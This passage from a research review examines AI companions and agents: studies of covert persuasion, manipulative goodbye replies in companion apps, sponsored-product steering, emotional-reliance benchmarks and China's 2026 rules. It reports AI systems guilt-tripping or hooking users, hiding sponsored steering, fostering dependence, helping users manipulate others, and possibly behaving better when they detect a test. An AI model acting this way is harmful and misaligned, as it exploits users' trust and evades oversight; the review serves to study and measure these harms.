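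This trial is good evidence that a month's familiarity with an assistant doesn't make its covert political arguments powerful. People who trusted the assistant beforehand changed their views somewhat more than those who didn't (0.060 compared with 0.021), but that difference could easily be due to chance. A month of paid tasks is also very different from a friendship or romance. And the assistant had to wait for the user to raise a suitable subject, whereas an agent with a heartbeat could raise one itself.

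### Whether memory adds influence

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind varied a chatbot's memory. They had 992 people discuss relationship problems with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no memory of earlier sessions, another had summaries of them, and a third had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire.

Over the week, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful, at much the same rate. On the last day, the researchers tested overreliance with a task in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People whose chatbot had remembered them accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did, but they accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (0.17 standard deviations). Accepting a plausible idea is not really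 a mistake, and this difference comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons.

Memory therefore seems to matter less than repeated contact, which is consistent with the small effects of memory in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. Neither trial lasted long enough for a system to build up the detailed record a personal agent might have after a year, and neither used a system instructed to exploit its information about users.

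*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), a smaller study, gives some idea of how users experience steering in a continuing relationship. For a month, 22 adults chatted with "Day", a companion with conversational goals that they didn't know about. Some felt pushed when Day kept asking about their feelings, and felt it was taking over when it abruptly changed the subject. The researchers then showed participants Day's instructions and its notes about them. Some felt more in control afterwards, while for others the discovery spoiled their experience of the companion. Participants had sensed some of the steering, but the study did not measure whether it changed any of their decisions.

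### Political opinions and personal decisions

Political opinion is convenient to study because researchers can ask many people the same question. But the results may be a poor guide to how an AI companion could influence someone's decisions about their own life.

AI systems have many more chances to influence users on personal matters. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, while everyday money and work came up in 4.5%. People with AI companions often talk to them about their own lives, so a companion would have frequent chances to comment.

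Personal decisions are also harder to check. Ruth can read other people's arguments about basic income, but she has no similar source on whether her sister is good for her. She may have told only her agent about the quarrel, and it has heard only her side.

A change of opinion can also fade, as most of it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but a decision may have lasting consequences even if the person soon regrets it. If Ruth feels sure for one evening that she should resign, and does, her resignation still stands when she is no longer sure by the weekend.

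On the other hand, people know a great deal about their own lives. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it. Ruth has known her sister for decades, so her opinion of her sister may be much harder to change.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) gave 233 people hypothetical choices about money and about emotional matters such as resolving a conflict. In the emotional scenarios, about 42% of those who talked to a manipulative AI shifted towards a harmful option, against 12.8% of the comparison group. An AI given established psychological strategies was no more effective than one given only a manipulative goal. But participants had nothing to lose in an imaginary conflict, which may have made them easier to sway.

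The other experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), gave 2,012 regular e-book readers a real choice of a book to receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When people used a search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot instructed to promote those titles. When the chatbot came with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, the figure fell to 40.7%, and only about one person in seven reported noticing any bias.

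The effect is far larger than that of eight weeks of covert political persuasion, probably because the user had raised the subject herself and was about to decide. But many of the books might have suited her equally well, so a small push could determine her choice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could change a major decision, such as one about marriage.

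### Replies to a goodbye

Companies that run companion apps have an obvious interest in keeping users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examined whether people say goodbye to chatbots, which would signal that they are about to leave. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of chats, and more often in long ones.

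The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two people checked the replies for six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. They found at least one in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. The researchers report an average of 37%, which excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

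The audit shows what the apps did at the time, after very short conversations. It can't show whether the replies came from developers' prompts or from training (see "Arguments for why autonomy and attachment would make harm worse").

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

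| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and refuses to let her go | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: complains that she hasn't answered | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
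| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hook worked best. It drew more than 14 times as many messages as the neutral reply and did not significantly increase people's intention to leave the app, so a company that tracked only these measures would choose it. The needy reply held people for less than half as long as the hook and made many of them want to quit.

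Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people said again that they were leaving. Many were also polite, and some reassured the companion as they left.

These experiments have limits. The longest average delay was a minute and 38 seconds. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less eager to leave than someone who needed to go. Intention to leave an imaginary app is also weak evidence of what users of a real one would do, particularly if they are attached to it.

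In another experiment, the researchers compared the hook's effect after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation and found no difference, so an app evidently doesn't need a relationship with a user to exploit curiosity. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, and the researchers suggest that a single brief chat is too shallow to produce it. To test this, they would have to recruit people who had used their companion app for months.

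Interviews suggest that some users do feel guilt in these relationships. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, defines these patterns as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that people serve the product's interests over their own. One person interviewed for the paper had a romantic AI companion that would suddenly plead not to be abandoned. This user sometimes comforted it and sometimes had the app generate a different reply, but felt bad about erasing the original. Other users described companions that started arguments, which used up their free messages, so they had to pay to reconcile.

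No experiment appears to have tested appeals to keep users talking when they come from an agent with a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent without a prompt. Such an agent could send the appeal an hour after its user had left.

### Manipulative techniques and their success

Needy replies that drive people away are still attempts at manipulation. To separate attempts from results, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques, from its efficacy, which is how much it changes what people believe or do. Using the techniques is a harm of process, because it disrespects the person's reasoning even when it fails. A harmful outcome requires that the attempt works and that the change is bad for her. (Some legal bans on manipulation depend on harm of the second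 kind, as "How regulators identify and assess these harms" explains.)

Nine experiments at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a public policy, or on which of two investments or two food supplements to choose. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of shifting their view in one direction, or read cards with arguments for one side. Afterwards the researchers asked for their view again and invited them to act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

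The researchers gave the model the same goal under two different instructions. In the first, they told it to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and claims of urgency. In the second, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. In the policy conversations, where the researchers measured propensity, the model used at least one technique in 30.3% of replies under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second. It therefore sometimes manipulated people without being told to.

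The additional manipulation often made no difference. On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. On investments and health, the model did better with the openly manipulative instruction on some measures but not on others. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, so results in one area don't reliably predict results in another.

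People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it disparaged outsiders. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, the pattern resembles the results of the farewell experiments, where the neediest reply was among the least effective.

A developer who counts only manipulative phrases could approve a model that sways people easily, or reject one that nobody believes. Measuring only changes of mind also has a drawback, because the efficacy figures include honest persuasion as well as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, romance or mental health, and their participants used the model only once.

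### Influence without a persuasive message

All these experiments study what a system writes to a person. An agent can also influence people through the options it presents and the actions it takes.

Suppose Ruth is looking for a flat and 20 would suit her equally well, one of them owned by a company that pays the agent's developer. If she sees all 20 and picks at random, she takes the company's flat 5% of the time. If the agent shows her three, always including that one, the figure rises to 33%. If she has told the agent to book a flat itself, it can be 100%. The agent need not write anything false or flattering, and every flat it mentions may be a good one. (The numbers are invented.)

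In a mild version of this in the book experiment, the chatbot only placed sponsored titles first and described them neutrally, and 26.8% of people picked one, not significantly more than with the search engine. Order alone may therefore have little effect when people can easily look further. An agent that filters the list or makes the purchase gives its user less to look at, and no experiment described here measured the effect of this.

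In tests with simulated users, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, found that an outside provider could lead an otherwise well-behaved proactive assistant to favour the provider's product. The users then chose that product more often, although the information about it was still accurate and the final decision was still theirs. Simulated users may be more or less compliant than people, so the tests show that this kind of steering is possible, but not how often it would succeed with real people.

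Researchers disagree about how to classify such influence. Akbulut and colleagues separate manipulation from nudging, which changes how options are arranged, and their measure of propensity covers only wording. Under the definition used here, an agent manipulates Ruth if it bypasses her judgment. It would do that by hiding 17 suitable flats to benefit a sponsor, but not by hiding them because she asked for a short list.

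Requiring Ruth's approval protects her only partly, because she can reject a flat the agent proposes but can't object when it leaves out flats she has never heard of. The agent may also make some choices without asking her. When it declined her sister's visit, it changed how Ruth would spend Sunday, and perhaps how often her sister would invite her again, without saying anything to persuade her. An experimenter who read only the conversation between Ruth and the agent would find nothing wrong. To detect this kind of influence, researchers who vary whose interests an agent serves would have to compare its actions as well as its advice.

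## Tests run on models and agents

Trials with people take weeks, and researchers can't ethically expose participants to the worst behaviour they suspect. Developers also need evidence before they release a model. Researchers and developers therefore test the model itself, either on stored conversations or with a simulated user played by another language model. These tests show how a model behaves in situations the testers chose, but not how users are affected afterwards. Most involve chatbots. Only one of the relationship benchmarks below ran on agent software, and it did not test whether owners come to rely on their agents.

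### How a test for emotional reliance works

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added a set of conversations called "emotional reliance" to the tests OpenAI reports in its system cards, which describe a model's safety testing.

Such a test starts with a written policy. OpenAI's policy covers output related to unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The testers then collect difficult conversations. OpenAI built its set around cases that its existing models did not handle well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes these as typically very long conversations that already contain mistakes by past models. The tested model writes the next reply, and a second language model, the grader, decides whether that reply breaks the policy. The score is the share of replies that do not break it.

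Suppose a chatbot has agreed for weeks that it understands Ruth better than her sister does, and Ruth now writes that she has cancelled Sunday's visit with her sister to talk to the chatbot. The grader should fail the chatbot if it replies that she needs nobody else, and pass it if it offers to talk but asks whether she might still see her sister. The grader should also pass the chatbot if it coldly refuses to discuss her feelings. This is because the grader checks only for violations, so a high score doesn't show that a model gives good support.

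### OpenAI's scores from October 2025 to August 2026

The scores below come from the October addendum, OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August update.

| Card | Model | Score | What the grader judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.507 | The last reply |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.976 | The last reply |
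| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | The last reply |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.938 | The last reply |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 | The last reply |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.955 | The last reply |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.989 | Every reply to a simulated user |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.961 | Every reply to a simulated user |
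| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.965 | Every reply to a simulated user |

The score nearly doubled between the two versions of GPT-5. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, so much of the improvement is probably real. Some of it could come from how OpenAI chose the conversations. Suppose two equally good models each fail 5% of conversations, independently and at random. If testers keep only the conversations that the first model failed, that model will score 0 and the second about 0.95. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, but it would still have put the older model at a disadvantage.

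OpenAI says that error rates on its difficult test set do not represent ordinary traffic, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.961 doesn't mean that one ChatGPT reply in 25 encourages unhealthy reliance. To estimate real rates, the company also measures live conversations while it tries out a new model on some users. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the test set but better in the live measurements. Bad replies are so rare in live use that the early measurements have wide margins of error.

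The August 2026 scores also come from a different test, in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes and the grader checks every reply instead of only the last. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, so the fall from 0.976 to 0.961 doesn't show that its models got worse. Within the August card, the failure rate rose from 1.1% for the June model to 3.9% for Sol. OpenAI did not count this difference as statistically significant, and its live experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance.

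The same card has a separate set for teenagers, on which Sol scored 0.921 and Luna 0.927. The standard for teenagers is stricter, and OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play with them, so these scores can't be compared with those for adults either.

### Newer benchmarks and how researchers checked them

Several research groups have built tests that cover more than policy violations. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionBench*, test whether a model gives useful emotional support or only sounds warm. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, look for helpful and harmful behaviour towards adults and teenagers. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, test whether an agent will help its user manipulate someone else. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships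 with Chatbots* (2025) describes a detector that runs during a conversation. The benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) evaluates undesirable dynamics in AI and cites both the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues and Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments.

| Test | Material | Check against human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 500 simulated people, one 20-turn conversation each, in Chinese and in English | No comparison with counsellors or other experts |
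| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 48,540 conversations of up to six turns | Most experts agreed with the model judge in 83.3% of reviewed cases |
| Tan and colleagues | 110 single requests, plus 40 longer scenarios | Three people labelled 60 replies |
| *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* | 30 dialogues written by Claude | None |

### Warmth and substance

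CompanionBench tests models in conversations with simulated people, whose private thoughts are arranged in layers that the program reveals only if the model responds well. One simulated woman is afraid of getting married. At first she will explain how she chose her partner, but her deepest fear is losing control of her life. If the model takes her fear seriously, the next layer opens. If it tells her affectionately that nerves are normal and that the couple will be so happy, the layer closes again, because she can't bear being told she is overthinking it. A judge model labels each reply, and fixed rules then determine how far she should open up. Three judge models also score the whole conversation on ten capabilities, including tolerating uncertainty without rushing to fix it and challenging someone when that would help.

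Liu and colleagues tested 28 models. Even weak ones could usually recognise and validate an emotion, but scores for tolerating uncertainty ranged from 8.6 out of 10 at the top to 3.08 at the bottom. Empty encouragement and forced cheerfulness were among the most common faults in almost every model. Three models designed for role-play ranked in the bottom five in English. GPT-4o ranked second to last in both languages, yet many ChatGPT users had been upset when GPT-5 replaced it, so people can evidently become fond of a model that does badly on this test.

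When Liu and colleagues repeated the judging for CompanionBench, the models came out in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.996 in Chinese and 0.953 in English). This shows that the ranking is stable, but not that a counsellor would agree with it. The benchmark also counts deeper disclosure as a success, although Zhang and colleagues linked a greater willingness to confide in a companion chatbot to lower well-being. It doesn't measure reliance, so a model could score well even if it became the only one a user confides in.

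### Adults and teenagers

ImpactBench covers 809 behaviours drawn from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. For each behaviour, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with an adult and a teenage version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behaviour occurred. The scenarios planned some of the user's moves, such as bringing up a deadline at the third turn, so that every tested model faced the same pressure. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that, across ten models, desirable behaviours appeared in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for them, while the models avoided harmful behaviours in only 53.1% of the conversations that tested for those.

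ImpactBench's "Emotional Dependence" tests cover 12 harmful behaviours, such as claiming to understand the user as nobody else does. The ten models avoided these behaviours in 35.0% of conversations on average, and the best, Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 59.7%. OpenAI's scores are above 0.96, but they measure single replies rather than whole conversations. A model that passes 96.5% of single replies would pass six in a row about 81% of the time (0.965⁶), if the replies were independent. The rest of the gap may come from ImpactBench's stricter criteria and the greater pressure its simulated users apply. For example, a model fails for using pet names, and reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 70.9% of the conversations they sampled.

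Models did better with teenagers than with adults across the whole benchmark, but not on emotional dependence. The desirable behaviours in that group appeared in 66.7% of conversations with adults and 58.9% with teenagers. Models were also 10 percentage points more likely to claim thoughts or feelings about a teenager than about an adult. These differences are a good reason to run a larger test, but they are weak evidence that models treat teenagers worse in this area, because each behaviour had only 30 conversations per age group. The 10-point difference amounts to three conversations, and the fall from 66.7% to 58.9% amounts to seven out of 90.

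On four behaviours that several experts rated, pairs of experts gave the same verdict in 44.4% to 73.3% of cases. The choice of judge may also have affected the ranking, because GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge and came second overall, behind GPT-5.6 Terra. In CompanionBench, judge models favoured models from their own company by about 0.2 to 0.3 points, so Liu and colleagues used judges from three companies and corrected for how strict each one was.

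### Manipulation of other people

Of the benchmarks in this section, only the one by Tan and colleagues, published in June 2026, ran on agent software. It tested an OpenClaw agent with a small Llama model and simulated tools. In half of the 110 requests, the user wants to manipulate someone, for example by keeping them "emotionally hooked" through repeated messages. In the other half, the user suspects that someone is manipulating her and wants advice. An agent that refused every request about secrecy or jealousy would fail to help the second group of users, so Tan and colleagues scored harmful help and protective help separately.

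The agent gave harmful help in response to 69.1% of the manipulative requests, and a general safety instruction lowered this only to 60.0%. Tan and colleagues then added a filter that blocked replies that a judge model rated as risky. The same judge found no harmful help in the remaining replies, but this was close to guaranteed because its own ratings had determined which replies were removed. A second judge also found none, but it had rated only 36.4% of the unfiltered replies as harmful. Three human annotators agreed almost perfectly on what counted as a refusal (an alpha of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately on what counted as harmful help (0.49).

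These results are about people using agents to influence others, such as when Ruth asks for a message that will make her sister feel guilty. They don't show whether the agent would make Ruth herself more dependent on it.

### Detection during a conversation

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment to a character or, in this research, a chatbot. *Response and Prompt Evaluation* tested whether a language model can spot one early enough to intervene. After every message, its detector gives Claude Opus 4.1 the conversation so far and asks five times whether the relationship is parasocial. In principle, the detector could then block or rephrase the chatbot's reply before the user sees it.

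When the rule required all five answers to be yes, the detector flagged all ten parasocial dialogues, usually within the first three messages, and none of the other 20. A majority vote wrongly flagged six of the ten dialogues in which the chatbot was merely sycophantic, and a rule requiring only one yes wrongly flagged nine of them.

Claude both wrote and judged the dialogues, and it may have made the parasocial ones more obvious than real conversations are. Even if the dialogues were realistic, a detector with no false alarms in 20 dialogues could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. Nguyen and colleagues tried detection on real donated chats and met the difficulties described under "Chat records and surveys of people who already use these systems". The method also uses about ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot.

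### Why single replies mislead

A bad reply can come in the middle of a conversation that ends well. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help with a job offer. The model began with sensible questions. When the user lost patience, it told her to turn down the offer, and when she challenged that advice, it went back to discussing the trade-offs. A grader who read only the last reply would have passed the model, but a real user might already have written to the employer to decline.

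A small failure rate also adds up over a long relationship, as it does for an agent that runs often. Someone who chats every evening could receive 200 replies within weeks. If each reply passes with probability p, and replies are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 200 replies is 1 − p²⁰⁰, which is about 98% when p is 0.98 and about 18% when p is 0.999. To keep that chance to 1%, the model could fail only about one reply in 20,000. Testers would need roughly 60,000 replies without a failure to be 95% confident that the model met that standard. OpenAI's scores can't be used for p, because they come from conversations chosen for their difficulty.

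The replies of an agent with memory are also unlikely to be independent of one another. Suppose that each reply has a 0.1% chance of encouraging Ruth to avoid her sister. If the agent saves one of these replies as a fact about the relationship, it will read that note before later conversations, and the chance might rise to 5% (an invented figure). The chance of at least one failure in 200 replies is still 18%. But if the first failure comes halfway through and is saved, about five more will probably follow, compared with an expected 0.1 if the replies were independent. Memory can also help, since an agent that has saved Ruth's wish to see more of her sister may give better advice from then on.

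Memory can concentrate failures among a few users. If nine agents in ten never fail and the tenth fails 20% of the time because of its notes, the overall pass rate is 98%, the same as if every agent failed 2% of the time. But the tenth agent's user gets about 40 bad replies out of 200, while the other users get none. To tell these situations apart, testers would have to follow the same simulated person for months and report results per person as well as per reply.

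### Measuring change over months

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that safety tests need to track how people change as they use a model. In their example, a person who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be curious about the subject or exploring it, while ten mentions spread over ten weeks may be a sign of a more serious problem. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, and the paper cites research showing that language models are poor at judging how much time has passed. A model that can't tell the two cases apart may respond wrongly to both.

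They call for measures of how people's behaviour shifts, data sets that follow the same people over long periods, and training methods that use both. One suggestion is to track these measurements over time and look for the point at which change speeds up. In an invented example, one user's reliance is 2 on some scale in each of five months, while another's goes 1, 1.2, 1.6, 2.4, 3.8. Both average 2, but only the second user is developing a problem. Training could then penalise a model for patterns of replies that tend to come before such a rise, whereas current methods mostly reward what a person prefers at the moment.

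The monthly scores are hard to collect. Researchers can use established questionnaires on loneliness or attachment, but people tire of filling them in. A language model could instead estimate the scores from what a user writes, but someone may be lonely without ever mentioning it. Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates a starting point and warn that they are only weak approximations. The method also requires storing and analysing months of intimate conversation, so they recommend asking people to renew their consent during the study.

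Mitchell and colleagues consider randomised trials, records of ordinary use, and simulations. Simulations let researchers study dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk and run through a year of conversation quickly. The three methods have different weaknesses, so a pattern that appears in all of them would be more convincing than one that appears only in a simulation.

### The limits of simulated users

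Tests with simulated users can show how a model treats someone but not how that treatment affects the person, because a simulated user can produce what a lonely person might write but can't become lonely or lose touch with family. How well these tests show a model's behavior depends on how realistic the simulated user is. Mitchell and colleagues note that long simulations tend to drift into unlikely events, and that a simulator told to play someone of a certain age or background may fall back on stereotypes. It is also hard for a simulator to keep a personality steady while the person's circumstances change, as they would over a year. And because a simulator draws on its training data, it can't reveal a kind of harm that is absent from that data.

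Liu and colleagues trained their simulator on tens of thousands of real conversations to make it more realistic, and it became better at predicting what real users write. But people revealed something deeply personal in response to good support in only 2.28% of the real messages, so Liu and colleagues had to add artificial examples. The simulator is therefore least grounded in real behaviour during these disclosures, which are the most important moments in a conversation.

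The tested model may also notice that the user isn't real and behave better than it otherwise would. A simulated Ruth who, within six messages, brings up her sister, her loneliness and her plan to cancel a visit may be easy to recognise as a test. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI warned that a lack of observed failures in alignment tests, which were unrelated to emotional reliance, does not establish reliability across settings. It advised reading such results alongside its findings on whether the model was aware of being tested.

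### What agent benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks for agents usually test whether a model obeys a harmful instruction, falls for a hidden command in a web page or misuses a tool. Wang and colleagues object that these tests don't vary the user's role, which includes what she knows about the agent's powers, what she can see it doing, when she can stop it and whether she can undo the result. In many of the incidents they collected, the agent had misread an ordinary request. Nobody had attacked it or asked for anything unsafe, and the user could have caught the mistake if she had seen the plan first.

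Some developers test for some of these risks. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 has sections on accidental data destruction and on whether the model asks for confirmation while operating a computer. Even a model that asks when it should gives little protection if its owner has turned off the confirmation prompts.

Wang and colleagues propose testing the configuration as well as the model. Testers would keep the model and the task the same and change the settings. For each of the paper's 12 failure modes, they would ask whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone the failure, and who else it harmed. They would describe what each configuration allows people to do, without reducing it to a score.

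### A test of a whole configuration

The proposal by Wang and colleagues could be extended to agents that keep up a relationship with users. In the table, "synthesis" marks the parts that nobody appears to have proposed as a test. These parts combine findings from code inspections, incidents and experiments, and still need validation.

| Part of the test | What the testers do | What they record | Status |
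|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Run the same model on the same task with different settings | What the user could see, stop and undo, and who else suffered harm | Published proposal: Wang and colleagues |
| Elapsed time | Put the same warning signs into one day or ten weeks | Whether the agent responds differently | Published idea: Mitchell and colleagues. Its use with agents is synthesis |
| Memory | Let the agent form a wrong belief about the user, then correct it | Whether its later actions still follow the old belief | Synthesis |
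| Proactive contact | Switch the timer and the rules for outreach on or off | How often, when and why the agent writes first | Synthesis |
| Refusals | Turn down an offer, or ask for no messages in the evening | Whether the agent respects this days later, including after a restart | Synthesis |
| Reversibility | Interrupt the agent halfway through an action | Whether a stop command from a phone works, and what the user can restore | Published question: Wang and colleagues. The phone test is synthesis |

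A test run could simulate a month of Ruth's life, including her mailbox, calendar and sister, so that no real person receives a message. On day 2, the simulated Ruth complains about her sister. On day 5, she says they have made up, and on day 8 she asks the agent not to write in the evenings. On day 20, her sister suggests a visit. The testers also run the same month without the complaint. If the agent consistently declines the visit only when Ruth has complained, the old complaint is still influencing it.

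To check what an agent has forgotten, testers need to compare what it does, because neither its settings nor its own statements are reliable evidence. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, ChatGPT addressed people, including users who had turned memory off, by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations.

Now suppose that the agent makes the same mistake under three configurations and writes a refusal to Ruth's sister.

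| Configuration | Could Ruth see the refusal first? | Could she stop it? | What could she undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends mail at once | No | No | Nothing, though she could apologise |
| The agent notifies her and waits 30 minutes | Yes, if she checks her phone | Yes, for 30 minutes | Nothing once the message has gone |
| The agent needs her approval | Yes | Yes | There is nothing to undo |

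A benchmark that scored only the model's decision would give all three the same result.

A full test with two settings each for memory, proactive contact, approval and delay would cover 16 configurations. If one of them causes a certain failure in 5% of runs, testers would miss it about 36% of the time with 20 runs and about 5% of the time with 60. Sixty month-long runs of each configuration would add up to 960 simulated months. Testers could reduce this by starting with the combinations that people use most.

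Some of the questions also require tests with real people. A simulated Ruth reads every notification and notices every odd entry in a log, but a real owner may approve requests without reading them or never open the log. Researchers could give people the same interface, plant a few mistakes and count how many they catch. If only one owner in ten notices a wrongly declined invitation within the 30 minutes, the delay protects far fewer people than it would in the simulation.

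## How regulators identify and assess these harms

Developers mostly decide for themselves which tests to run on their models and agents, but regulators have begun to set requirements. Each regulator has had to decide whom its rules cover, what counts as harm, what evidence a company must produce and who checks it. Most rules on emotional reliance are written for chatbots and companions, while the few on agents mainly concern permission to act. Neither kind fully covers a system that acts without supervision and also keeps up relationships with users.

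### China's rules on emotional interaction

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a Japanese translation of the full text. The Measures cover services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating. In its guide *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins considers the Measures unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

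The draft, Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), was broader and applied to any product that imitated a person and interacted emotionally with users. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the rules' effect would depend on whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version covers only continuing interaction and excludes customer service, work assistants, education and similar services. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes this as an exclusion for task-oriented AI, but the exclusion applies only if the service involves no continuing emotional interaction. A work assistant that keeps its user company every evening could therefore still fall under the Measures.

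Article 8 bans providers from pandering to users to the point of causing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their legitimate interests. Both bans require a form of influence and a harmful result, so a user's attachment alone does not violate them. Article 10 prohibits providers from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or get them addicted.

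Providers must also watch for signs of excessive dependence and, when a user shows them, display a prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears to be at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 19 forbids providers from keeping users talking after they ask to leave, which seems to rule out the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

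The Measures do not define excessive dependence, so providers have to decide how to detect it. A provider could count hours, but heavy use isn't the same as dependence. It could also use a model to read the conversations, but if signs of dependence are rare, most of the conversations it flags may be false alarms. A false alarm does little damage if the provider only shows a pop-up, but it could do considerable damage if the provider calls the user's family.

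It is also uncertain how much the reminders help. The women who built their own companions knew they were talking to software and became attached anyway. The two-hour rule suits long sessions better than frequent short ones. If Ruth talks to her agent from half past six until eleven, she gets two reminders. If it sends her a few messages every half hour from morning to night, she may get none, depending on how the provider defines continuous use.

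Providers must assess their own services before launch, when they add related features, after major technical changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They report on topics such as time spent, users' ages, complaints and how they handle emergencies. The required topics don't explicitly include dependence or contact with other people, so a provider could cover every topic without knowing whether its users see less of their friends. Provincial offices of the CAC review the reports each year and can order a new assessment or inspect the company. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it.

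The fines are small for a large company. They run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed. An order to stop offering the service would cost far more. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures for loose definitions and reliance on a single criterion to identify vulnerable people. It recommends that regulators also consider users' mental state, and proposes a risk test before services reach the public.

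Around the time the Measures took effect, the platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced they were suspending their "AI agent" features. According to 杨 (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, these included customised romantic partners, recreations of dead people and chatbots built around a character. They were different from the agents that run errands or manage email. The Measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, so the companies appear to have withdrawn more than the rules required.

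### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

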